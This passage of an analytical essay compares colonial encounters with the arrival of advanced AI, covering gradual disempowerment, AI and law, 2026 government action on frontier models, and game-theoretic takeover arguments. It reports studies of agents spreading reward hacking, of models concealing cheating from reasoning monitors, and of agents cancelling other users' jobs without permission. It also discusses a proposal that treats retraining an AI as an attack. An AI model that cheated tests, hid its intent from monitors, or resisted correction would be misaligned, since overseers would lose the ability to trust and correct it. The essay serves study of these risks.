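| Central taxation | Nationwide land tax from 1873 | Much stronger from the 1890s | Weak, with provinces keeping much of the money |
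| Rivalry among foreign powers | Several traders, none of them dominant | Britain and France both wanted a buffer between their colonies | Treaties let each power claim what the others had won |
| Access to foreign knowledge | Dutch books, tours abroad and hired experts | Royal tutors and advisers from several countries | Translations and foreign-built arsenals, but official exams tested the Confucian classics until 1905 |

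Warnings helped only people who could act on them. In the 1840s the Chinese scholar Wei Yuan published a long geography of the foreign powers that explained how to resist them. It had little influence at the Qing court, but Japanese publishers issued about 20 editions of parts of it soon after Perry's visit.

Economists have stressed governments' ability to tax. Tuan-Hwee Sng and Chiaki Moriguchi found in 2014 that China taxed its people less than Japan did even before 1850. They argue that an emperor could not supervise distant officials in so large a country, so he kept taxes low to stop officials from extorting so much that peasants revolted. In 2018 they and Mark Koyama added that Japan faced a threat from the sea, which one central government could best meet, while China had to defend several distant frontiers. The historian Stephen Halsey takes a more favourable view of China's Qing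 government, arguing in *Quest for Power* (2015) that its officials built a stronger state after 1850 and that this helps explain why China never became a colony.

Burma made reforms similar to Siam's but still lost its independence. King Mindon, who ruled from 1853 to 1878, built factories, paid officials salaries and sent missions to Europe. But Britain already held Burma's coast and did not want a buffer state there. When the Burmese court sought closer ties with France, British troops took the capital in about two weeks in November 1885. Reform was probably not enough to keep a small state independent unless the foreign powers also held one another back. There are too few cases to tell how much each advantage contributed.

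### Indirect rule

Under indirect rule, local institutions keep their names and ceremonies while outsiders make the important decisions. For example, Britain's 1874 treaty with the Malay state of Perak required the sultan to accept a British official whose advice "must be asked and acted upon" on everything except Malay religion and custom.

Governments could also lose control to their creditors. Egypt's ruler, the khedive Ismail, borrowed heavily to build railways, canals and a modern army, and could not pay the interest. In 1876 he had to let European commissioners receive part of Egypt's taxes directly and European controllers supervise its budget. British troops occupied the country in 1882. Egypt still had a khedive, a cabinet and its own laws, but in 1884 the British government ruled that Egyptian ministers who refused its advice on important matters must resign.

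China lost control of its customs revenue through one of its own government departments. The Qing had hired foreigners to run the customs service since the 1850s, and the service was honest and profitable. Until 1911 its foreign head calculated the duties, but Chinese officials received the money. During the revolution he took over the money as well, put it in foreign banks and paid China's foreign debts first. The service was still officially a Chinese department, but the government could spend only what was left after those payments.

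The political scientist Benedict Anderson argued in 1978 that even independent Siam resembled an indirectly ruled colony, because the king modernised it much as colonial officials were modernising its neighbours. The comparison is useful for understanding Siam's economy and bureaucracy, but it understates the king's authority, because he could choose advisers from rival countries.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) suggests that delegating decisions does not disempower people as long as they can still overrule the arrangement, replace it or reform the institutions around it. Japan kept that power over the foreign engineers it hired, because it could let their contracts expire, but Egypt's ministers could not dismiss the British.

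### The argument for gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could leave all of humanity in a position like Egypt's, even if no AI system tries to seize power. People influence governments and markets openly, by voting and choosing what to buy, but also because governments and firms can't work without them. A state that needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks has to keep enough of them healthy, educated and willing. Kulveit and colleagues think this need accounts for much of people's influence, and that people underrate it because they have never seen a society without it.

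Meiji Japan fits their account fairly well. The government first demanded taxes and military service from everyone, then faced a movement for an elected parliament. It allowed a parliament in 1890, but only men who paid at least 15 yen a year in direct national taxes, about 1 per cent of the population, could vote.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that if AI does most of the work and people lose their wages, firms will have less reason to produce what people want. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* replies that the profits would still go to human owners, whose AI systems could invest the money well, and that governments could tax any income AI systems earned and give the revenue to everyone else. *Also very rough response* answers that both solutions depend on the state to enforce property rights and collect the taxes. Another participant in that exchange adds that a worker who loses their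 savings can earn more, but a pensioner who loses their pension may starve.

The next question is whether the state would still serve people who pay it little tax. Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states", which live on oil or similar income and so can ignore their citizens more easily. The evidence for this is mixed. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth tends to go with less democracy. In 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over many decades and found no sign that oil had made them more authoritarian. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. Pensioners pay no tax on wages and do not serve in the army, yet politicians court them because they vote. But pensioners can rely on courts and police forces full of working people, so their case does not show that votes alone would be enough to make a state serve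 its citizens.

Replacing police and soldiers with AI would make a coup easier, but Kulveit and colleagues are more concerned about a slower effect. A government with good enough surveillance could stop protests before they grew, and would then have little reason to make concessions to protesters.

Officials and judges also use their own judgement when they apply a law. Kulveit and colleagues expect politicians to ask AI which laws to pass, how to word them and what existing law means. Elections would continue, but voters and ministers might no longer understand the decisions well enough to challenge them.

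Their argument about culture is more speculative. An ideology that ruined its followers used to die out with them, which limited the harm it could do. AI systems could keep such an ideology alive and spread it without human believers. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that people with money would still choose what to watch and read. *Also very rough response* points out that culture shapes what people want, and that poorly paid people abroad who run anonymous accounts already influence Elon Musk, the world's richest person. Neither side offers data on how strong this effect would be.

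Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that one institution would rescue another. If the government taxes AI to replace people's lost wages, they come to depend on the government just as it stops needing them. If the government protects people from manipulative AI content, it gains more control over what they see. Both remedies could still help despite these drawbacks. A country can write payments into its constitution or give everyone shares in AI companies, and both are harder to withdraw than a yearly grant.

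### Who would lose power

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that most people could lose influence but doubts that everyone would. If AI systems reliably did what their users wanted, the leaders of the main countries and AI companies could ask them for honest warnings, and these leaders are few enough to make a deal. The post guesses that all humans losing power while AI is under reliable control is a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from AI with harmful goals. It also argues that handing decisions to trustworthy AI could be good, because human leaders are often selfish and incompetent.

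*Also very rough response* gives the British monarchy as a counterexample. The government still collects taxes and makes laws in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in either. A commenter objects that English kings did not lose power peacefully. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I in 1649, and James II fled an invasion in 1688. Egypt's history supports both sides. Creditors gained control of its budget six years before any troops landed, but they needed an army to keep it.

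Another reply is that leaders might knowingly accept a bad bargain, such as a century of wealth and power after which their AI takes control. Leaders who refused could lose to rivals who accepted. This is possible, but the disagreement matters less to ordinary citizens than to leaders, because both sides think most people could lose their influence over the state, whether to a few owners and officials or to AI.

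Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks the scenario described by Kulveit and colleagues is too smooth, because all of its many feedback loops make the problem worse. Jedlička expects people to notice what is happening and organise, as the Luddites did when they broke textile machines in 1811–12. Some groups would depend on AI for their living and defend it, while others would lose their work and oppose it. The pace would also differ between countries, because the European Union regulates more strictly than the United States and China's ruling party controls its companies more tightly. Jedlička uses "social singularity" to mean a sudden break in society that people's expectations of very advanced AI could cause before such AI exists.

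The possibility of organised resistance is a good objection to the claim that the process would be "global and permanent", but such resistance can fail. Soldiers suppressed the Luddites. Satsuma's samurai rebelled after the Japanese government no longer needed them, and its conscript army defeated them. By contrast, Hollywood's screenwriters won limits on AI in 2023 by going on strike while the studios still needed them to write scripts. If this pattern holds, people are more likely to win protection if they bargain for it before AI can replace them.

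Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent gradual disempowerment. They suggest measuring it, for example by tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make and how much money those systems spend without supervision. A government could track both in its own departments.

### When AI agents use and write the law

In the treaty ports, foreigners could injure a local person and answer only to their own consul. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) describes a different problem with holding anyone responsible. In its example, a start-up founder gives AI agents a few instructions and then leaves them alone. One agent copies data from websites, possibly against their terms of service, and another prepares forecasts that may mislead investors. Even if an agent did something wrong, nobody could sue it, because an AI agent is not a legal person.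 It may also be hard to hold the founder responsible for something the agents did on their own.

Kolt calls such agents subjects of law in practice, because they obey or break it whatever their legal status. They would also be consumers of law. For example, an agent might buy market data under a contract and sue for a refund if the seller failed to deliver. They would be producers and enforcers of law too, since AI can already draft legislation, interpret contracts and write opinions like a judge's.

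The third role matters most for control. Kolt warns that legal rules could become more centralised and brittle, and easier for AI agents to manipulate. If every court used the same model to interpret contracts, similar cases would get similar rulings, which is fairer, but a mistake by the model would affect all of them. An agent that could test thousands of contract wordings on the same model might find one that reliably misled it.

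Kolt would design AI systems to follow the law and respect the values behind it. But the systems may help write the rules they follow, and human law was not written with them in mind. He hopes people and AI can reshape the law together without people losing their say in it.

Japan kept control of its laws while relying on a foreign adviser. A French lawyer, Gustave Boissonade, drafted much of its first modern civil code, which the government published in 1890. Critics objected that it did not suit Japanese families, and parliament voted in 1892 to postpone it. Three Japanese scholars then wrote a replacement, which borrowed heavily from German law and took effect in 1898. Japan could reject an expert's draft because it had trained people who could write another. A parliament that lets AI draft its laws would need to keep enough lawyers who can write replacements.

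### What governments did about AI in 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) notes that the order covered even the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company switched both models off for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

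The order used export controls, which normally restrict sales of sensitive technology abroad. ABC News reported in *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) that researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's main supplier of cloud computing, had found a way round Fable's safeguards that helped in finding software flaws. Anthropic replied that other public models could find the same flaws. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable returned for everyone the next day, but Mythos went only to government-approved American organisations. OpenAI also agreed to a government request to temporarily limit its new GPT-5.6 Sol to approved customers. Bove called the outcome a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

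A government can still shut down a leading AI model within hours, whereas Egypt's khedive had no such power over his creditors. But an order to shut down a model would not work if thousands of people had already downloaded it.

The government's judgement in this case is harder to defend than its power to block a model. It learned of the problem from a private company, and Anthropic says the order gave no specific reasons. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wants them to do so through a fair and transparent process set out in law. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result an arbitrary form of licensing and suggests that the administration wanted to punish Anthropic for an earlier dispute over military uses of Claude. That motive is unproven, but without published criteria, outsiders can't tell whether the government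 acted to punish Anthropic or out of caution.

An executive order on AI oversight had shown how much influence the industry had. Lawfare recounts that the White House cancelled a signing ceremony hours before it was due to begin, reportedly after technology leaders telephoned to object. Twelve days later the president signed a weaker version, which gives the government up to 30 days, instead of 90, to examine new models before release. Companies take part voluntarily, and Just Security points out that a compulsory licence would need a statute to authorise it. But after the June shutdown, a company might reasonably hesitate to refuse to take part. In August the administration reportedly completed the detailed rules without publishing them, and Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls them voluntary "in name only".

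Three states took a more open approach. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, both from 2026, describe laws for large developers of the most advanced models:

| State | In force | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53) | Since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report incidents within 15 days |
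| New York (RAISE Act) | From 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois (SB 315) | From the start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 |

Kolt notes that the California and New York laws both cover the risk that a model does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. The developer has to plan for this risk, so lawmakers did not have to decide whether an AI can commit a crime.

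These duties mainly give officials information, much as the Dutch reports did for the shogun. The duties alone do not give a state the power to stop a dangerous model or the staff to understand it. New York's law applies to developers with more than 500 million dollars in annual revenue, and the maximum fine for a first violation is 1 million dollars, less than 0.2 per cent of such a developer's annual revenue. A company that expected to gain more by hiding an incident might risk the fine.

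Illinois's audits should be more useful, because outsiders will check whether companies follow their own safety rules, but they don't begin until 2028. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project's forecasters thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. If the forecasters are right, the first auditors will be examining companies where AI already does most of the research, and they will probably need AI to help them follow that research.

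## Whether the danger depends on what the newcomers want

AI auditors usually want to know what a system is trying to do, and people ask the same about aliens. Most contact scenarios involve a single agent with a purpose, such as an invading fleet or an AI that wants to rule. These scenarios depend on four assumptions: that the newcomers are agents, that they act as one, that the hosts can find out their goals, and that any harm follows from those goals.

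Agents act on what they want, but newcomers can also cause harm that has nothing to do with their desires. The smallpox virus, which has no desires, killed emperors. Baum and colleagues describe other such cases. Visitors might accidentally crush people during an unrelated manoeuvre, or self-replicating probes might spread through the galaxy because of a design fault.

Philosophers disagree about whether today's AI systems are agents. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne cite an argument that current language models already have beliefs, desires and intentions. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, asks why a machine that plays chess or directs air traffic would have to want anything. The answer makes little difference to people who merely depend on the machine, because software without desires can still harm them. For example, a faulty CrowdStrike update shut down hospital computers.

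### Selfish and universalist newcomers

If the newcomers have goals, one key question for Baum and colleagues is whose interests they care about. The paper distinguishes a selfish ETI, which cares only about its own civilisation, from a universalist ETI, which cares equally about whatever it values, such as life or happiness, wherever it occurs.

Universalists might still destroy humanity. Suppose that visitors value only lives, and that Earth has 8 billion people. If the visitors could use Earth's resources to support 100 billion of their own kind, both selfish and universalist visitors would gain by replacing us. If they could support only 5 billion, selfish visitors would still attack but universalists would not. Universalists who valued having many civilisations might also attack before humanity could spread to other stars and wipe out its neighbours. Baum and colleagues note that some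 people have argued that Earth's ecosystems would be better off without humans.

The argument works only for universalists who add up value and accept no limits on how they increase it. Most people think a surgeon should not kill one healthy patient to save five others with that patient's organs, even though everyone's life counts equally. Aliens with a similar rule would leave Earth alone even if they could fill it with 100 billion happier beings.

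### Whether old civilisations would be peaceful

Baum and colleagues give two reasons to expect a long-lived civilisation to cooperate. Aggressive civilisations may tend to destroy themselves, so the survivors would be those that gave up aggression. Also, no civilisation can keep growing exponentially. If a civilisation started with one planet and its needs doubled every century, it would need over 100 billion planets after 3,700 years. Even at the speed of light, its ships could have reached only a small part of the galaxy by then. A long-lived civilisation must therefore have learned to live with slower growth, and may have no use for Earth.

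One proposed exception is a "maximally expansive" civilisation, which grows as fast as it can without collapsing and would probably consume Earth's resources on its way. Another civilisation might have collapsed, recovered and started expanding again.

A larger gap in the argument from survival is that it suggests only that old civilisations avoid wars that could destroy them, and attacking a much weaker society carries no such risk. At a conference in Berlin in 1884–85, European governments agreed on rules for claiming African territory, partly to avoid fighting one another, and then conquered most of the continent.

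### Whether almost any goal favours taking resources

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that AI systems with very different goals would want some of the same things, a claim philosophers call instrumental convergence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea in *Superintelligence* (2014). For example, an AI that only wants to calculate more digits of π can calculate more if it keeps running, keeps its goal, becomes smarter and gets more computers. It could have a reason to get rid of humans without hating them, because they might switch it off and they use energy and materials that it could use.

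Gallow objects that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help most people achieve their goals, but few try to become billionaires, because trying would take too much time and probably fail. A robot whose only goal is to bring someone milk as soon as possible would be foolish to stop and gather resources first.

To test the claim more precisely, Gallow imagines a superintelligence whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and calculates which choices it would probably make. When it has two options with different expected results, it is no more likely to prefer one than the other, because for every set of desires that favours one option, the opposite set favours the other.

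With more options, Gallow finds three weak biases:

- The AI tends to leave less to chance. Offered tea, coffee or a coin toss between them, an agent that prefers one drink never chooses the coin toss.
- It tends to keep its desires as they are.
- It tends to keep more choices open. Suppose one door leads to a single outcome and another to a choice of three. If each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, it takes the second door three times out of four.

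Gallow finds no general bias towards survival or acquiring resources, and concludes that the argument gives at best weak support to the view that superintelligence would lead to catastrophe by default. But Gallow accepts that keeping choices open can overlap with gaining resources. This leaves room for a more modest version of Bostrom's argument, since money and computers usually give their owner more choices. How far an AI would go to get them depends on what it would have to give up and what else it wants. Cappelen and colleagues point out that states also seek power, but do not usually try to destroy every competitor.

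The bias towards keeping the same desires is also in dispute. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that it is not irrational for an agent to drop a goal, because the agent then no longer has any reason to pursue it. Random desires are also a poor guide to what a real AI system will want, because developers train these systems for particular purposes. Gallow sets this problem aside to examine Bostrom's argument, and recommends more careful empirical work.

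### Striking first out of fear

Two sides that both want peace may still fight if neither can be sure what the other wants. The economist Thomas Schelling gave the example of a householder who comes downstairs with a gun and finds an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly, but each may shoot for fear that the other is about to. Political scientists call this a Hobbesian trap, after the philosopher Thomas Hobbes. In the table, the householder's score comes first:

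| | Burglar leaves | Burglar shoots |
|---|---|---|
| Householder holds fire | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Householder shoots | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the householder is sure that the burglar will leave, holding fire is better. If p is the chance that the burglar will shoot, holding fire is worth 4(1 − p) on average and shooting is worth 3(1 − p) + p, so shooting is better once p exceeds a half. But being shot is usually much worse than missing out on a few points. If being shot while holding fire scores −100 instead of 0, shooting is better once p exceeds about 1 per cent.

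The burglar can make the same calculation, so each also has to worry about what the other believes. *Higher Order Reasoning under Intent Uncertainty Reinforces the Hobbesian Trap* (2024) applies this problem to civilisations that cannot easily communicate. As its title indicates, the trap gets worse when they think further ahead about each other's reasoning.

The trap is strongest when each side can cripple the other by striking first. Newcomers have little to fear, at least for now, from a society that cannot hurt them. Liu Cixin's novel *The Dark Forest* (2008) gives them a reason to strike anyway by supposing that a weak civilisation might suddenly become strong. The universe in the novel is like a forest at night, full of hunters who shoot anyone they notice because waiting to find out whether a stranger is friendly would be too dangerous. This would explain why we hear nothing from other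 civilisations, since the survivors would be hiding.

This idea works better in fiction than as a strategy. Earth could not have hidden, because its atmosphere has contained oxygen from living things for about two billion years, and a good enough telescope could detect that oxygen from other stars. An attack would also be slow. If a weapon travelled at a tenth of the speed of light, an attacker 50 light years away would hit its target about 550 years after the event that alarmed the attacker. By then, the target might have settled other planets and would have good reason to retaliate.

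Jebari and Asker (2024), in *Saved by the Dark Forest*, argue that finding one civilisation nearby would suggest that many others exist unseen, and that this could prevent the trap. An attacker would risk showing all of them where it lives and how it treats strangers. But the possibility of unseen civilisations might also persuade a nervous one to stay silent, so it is a stronger reason not to attack than to send messages.

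Universe Today's *First Contact Could Turn Out Well for Humanity* describes a more hopeful reply by Steven Firth, who thinks both sides would see how much they could gain by cooperating. Brian Koberlein's *Place Your Bets*, summarising the same argument, adds that building technology requires cooperation, so we would already know something about any visitors' character. But the visitors' cooperation with one another is weak evidence of how they would treat us, since Pizarro's men also cooperated closely when they captured Atahualpa.

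### Legal rights for AI as a peace settlement

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein expects this kind of uncertainty to be especially serious with AI, because people have trouble measuring what AI systems can do or understanding how they work. He also expects commitment problems. He and the lawyer Peter Salib propose a way to make peace more attractive.

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, consider AI systems that are roughly as capable as people and whose goals partly conflict with ours. Under current law, a company can delete or retrain such a system whenever it likes, and Salib and Goldstein count this as an attack. An AI attack is anything that permanently stops people from pursuing their goals. They illustrate the conflict with these payoffs:

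| | Humans attack | Humans leave AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

This is worse than the burglar's situation, because each side does better by attacking even if it is certain the other is peaceful. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each.

A law against deleting AI systems might help, but only if the payoffs let humans make an AI work for them while treating it well enough that it prefers obeying to rebelling. In one version, the AI gets 1,500 and humans get 3,500. If the gain from a one-sided attack is 3,999 instead of 5,000, no such deal exists. Humans would have to give the AI at least 1,000, which would leave them with less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving it alone. The AI would also have reason to doubt that humans would keep a promise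 that required them to give up so much.

Salib and Goldstein would instead let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. An AI could design a vaccine in exchange for computing time, and a court could enforce the deal. No court could enforce a promise not to destroy humanity, because nobody would be left to sue if the AI broke it. But an attack would also end all future trade. In their example, each trade earns each side 3 points, so after 1,667 trades each side has more than the 5,000 points it could have gained by attacking.

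Salib and Goldstein say that if the two sides value future gains less than present ones, they will generally just need more trades, but this holds only if the sides discount the future very slightly. If each trade is worth 1 per cent less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 300. For trade to beat attack, each trade must be worth at least 99.94 per cent as much as the one before. With one trade a day, this means valuing gains a year from now at about 80 per cent of today's. That is plausible for patient traders, and Salib and Goldstein expect billions of deals rather than one a day.

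Even then, contracts don't remove fear. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that their improved game, like the encounter between the householder and the burglar, still has two stable outcomes. In one, the two sides keep trading, and in the other they attack each other. Salib and Goldstein hope granting rights would signal that people intend to choose trade.

They also accept that the incentives would fail with an AI so powerful that it could attack with almost no risk or effort and had nothing to gain from human work. To delay that, they would deny AI systems the right to improve themselves, copy themselves freely or keep their abilities secret. Trade and legal rights also failed to protect the Cherokee, who had treaties with the United States, traded with its citizens and won a case in its Supreme Court in 1832. The government still drove them from their land six years later, because settlers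 wanted the land more than they wanted Cherokee trade. If AI systems came to want land and energy more than anything people could sell them, property rights might protect people no better.

### Whether the two sides could understand each other

The Polish novelist Stanisław Lem doubted that humans could find out what a truly alien mind wanted. In *Solaris* (1961), scientists have spent generations studying a planet-wide ocean that seems to be alive. It sends the researchers living copies of people from their memories, which torments them. They never learn whether the copies are a gift, an experiment or something the ocean does without thinking. In *His Master's Voice* (1968), a team makes a new substance by following part of a signal from space, but never discovers what the signal is for.

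Philosophers also worry about translation. W. V. Quine imagined a linguist who hears a stranger say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word could mean "rabbit", "part of a rabbit" or "a rabbit at this moment", and pointing at more rabbits would not show which. In *A Game of Stars*, Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis (2018) complain that people who want to send messages to aliens have hardly considered such problems and assume that humans could translate a reply.

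Lem's novels are thought experiments rather than evidence, and people can often predict creatures they don't understand. Beekeepers know what makes bees sting without knowing what it is like to be a bee. Lem's picture, in which neither side understands the other, also fits AI poorly. AI systems have learned from an enormous amount of human writing and usually understand what people ask of them, but people understand much less about why the systems do what they do. Even a system's fluent explanation of its behaviour can leave out the real cause.

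### Whether the newcomers act as one

Salib and Goldstein treat all AI systems as a single player. They say this may be realistic, since millions of copies with identical goals would behave like one decision-maker if they could coordinate. Experiments from 2026 suggest that current systems often can't coordinate.

Being identical can even make it harder for agents to coordinate. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) tested groups of nine agents that could complete up to eight jobs between them. Groups running on Google's Gemini completed an average of 5.0 jobs. Giving every agent the same number made little difference, but giving each a different number raised the average to 7.25. Agents that think alike and see the same information tend to make the same choice and get in one another's way, and the different numbers gave them a reason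 to choose differently.

Agents that serve different people can have more serious problems. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared teams in which each user had a separate agent with a single agent that served everyone. In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers needed to run jobs overnight but had to share a computing budget too small for all of them. The scores are shares of the best possible result:

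| Arrangement | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One agent for everyone | 64% | 32% |
| Separate agents that can exchange messages | 30% | 12% |
| Separate agents that cannot | 7% | 2% |

As teams of Sonnet 5 agents grew from 4 to 16, the share that did anything fell from 66 to 10 per cent. GPT and Qwen agents were less passive, and cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without permission several times a night. Overall results were usually better on nights with such interference, though the users whose jobs were cancelled may have been unhappy about it.

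The agents wasted the budget because nobody took responsibility for deciding which jobs mattered most, though none of them intended the waste. When Paliskara and colleagues gave the Claude teams a leader with instructions to rank jobs by value, teams serving four or eight users did better than the single agent. An AI system can therefore be loyal to its user and still help produce a result that nobody wants. The same lack of coordination would hinder AI systems that were plotting together.

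Bad behaviour can spread between agents without the agents conspiring. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests was faulty, so correct code could not pass it. The instructions forbade writing code just to get past the faulty test. Seven per cent of agents working alone did so anyway, compared with 94 per cent of agents who saw that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat.

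Cheating spread even when it was caught. In one experiment an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet about a third of the agents who saw them still cheated. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheat in each network. Three rounds after cheating first spread, 30 per cent of agents were cheating. When honest agents warned their neighbours about the faulty test, the figure was 12 per cent.

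The agents' underlying models did not change during the experiments, so the difference came from what the agents saw their teammates do. Many agents wrote that the earlier acceptance had made cheating all right. Vaid also looked for signs of permission inside a small open model, which researchers could not do with an alien mind. On a scale where 0 meant working alone and 1 meant being told that cheating was allowed, the model scored 0.49 after seeing an accepted cheat and 0.35 after seeing the same cheat without a label.

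The experiments are good evidence that a group of AI agents can behave differently from its members, but weaker evidence of how often this happens in ordinary use. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. When agents in the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and it reported the faulty test every time it saw a cheat that had been accepted.

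### What training does to an AI system's goals

A model that behaves well in one setting may not do so in another, so Opus 5.5's record does not show that better training solves the problem. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model, Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

Developers shape an AI system's behaviour largely by having people rate its answers and training it to give the kind they prefer. Salib and Goldstein doubt that this will work well for more capable systems. If an AI wrote a million lines of complicated code, for example, raters could not reliably tell whether the code was safe.

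Punishing bad behaviour can also teach a system to hide it. Vaid describes a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor could detect cheating on coding tasks by reading a model's reasoning. When the researchers made the monitor's verdict part of the reward in training, agents under strong pressure to score well kept cheating but wrote reasoning that concealed their intent. In a 2026 study by Mitrani Hadida and colleagues, penalising only a model's final actions had a similar effect, and the hidden cheating carried over to new tasks. Developers can influence what their systems do but can't yet be confident that a system has the goals they tried to give it.

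### Which mechanisms need hostile intent

Knowing the newcomers' goals would help most against a deliberate takeover. Many other kinds of harm can begin without malice, as when missionaries gave steel axes to the Yir Yoront. The table shows the minimum each mechanism requires from the newcomers. "Indifference" means they pursue their own goals without caring what happens to the hosts, and "no agent" means a germ, tool or signal is enough.

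| Mechanism | Least it needs | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Market panic after the first news | No agent | A false report can start a bank run |
| Epidemics | No agent | Friendly visitors carry germs too |
| Takeover by a small force | Hostile intent, perhaps only indifference | Someone usually has to want control, but an AI might seize it just to secure resources |
| A first strike | Indifference and fear | Each side may attack because it expects the other to |
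| War among the hosts | No agent | Rivals may fight over a signal or a weapon |
| Lost work and dependence | Indifference | Sellers only have to offer a better price |
| Lost status and authority | No agent | New tools can change who has to ask whom for help |
| Experts who cannot keep up | No agent | A library left by a dead civilisation would be enough |
| Governments that stop deciding for themselves | Indifference | Egypt's creditors mainly wanted their money back |
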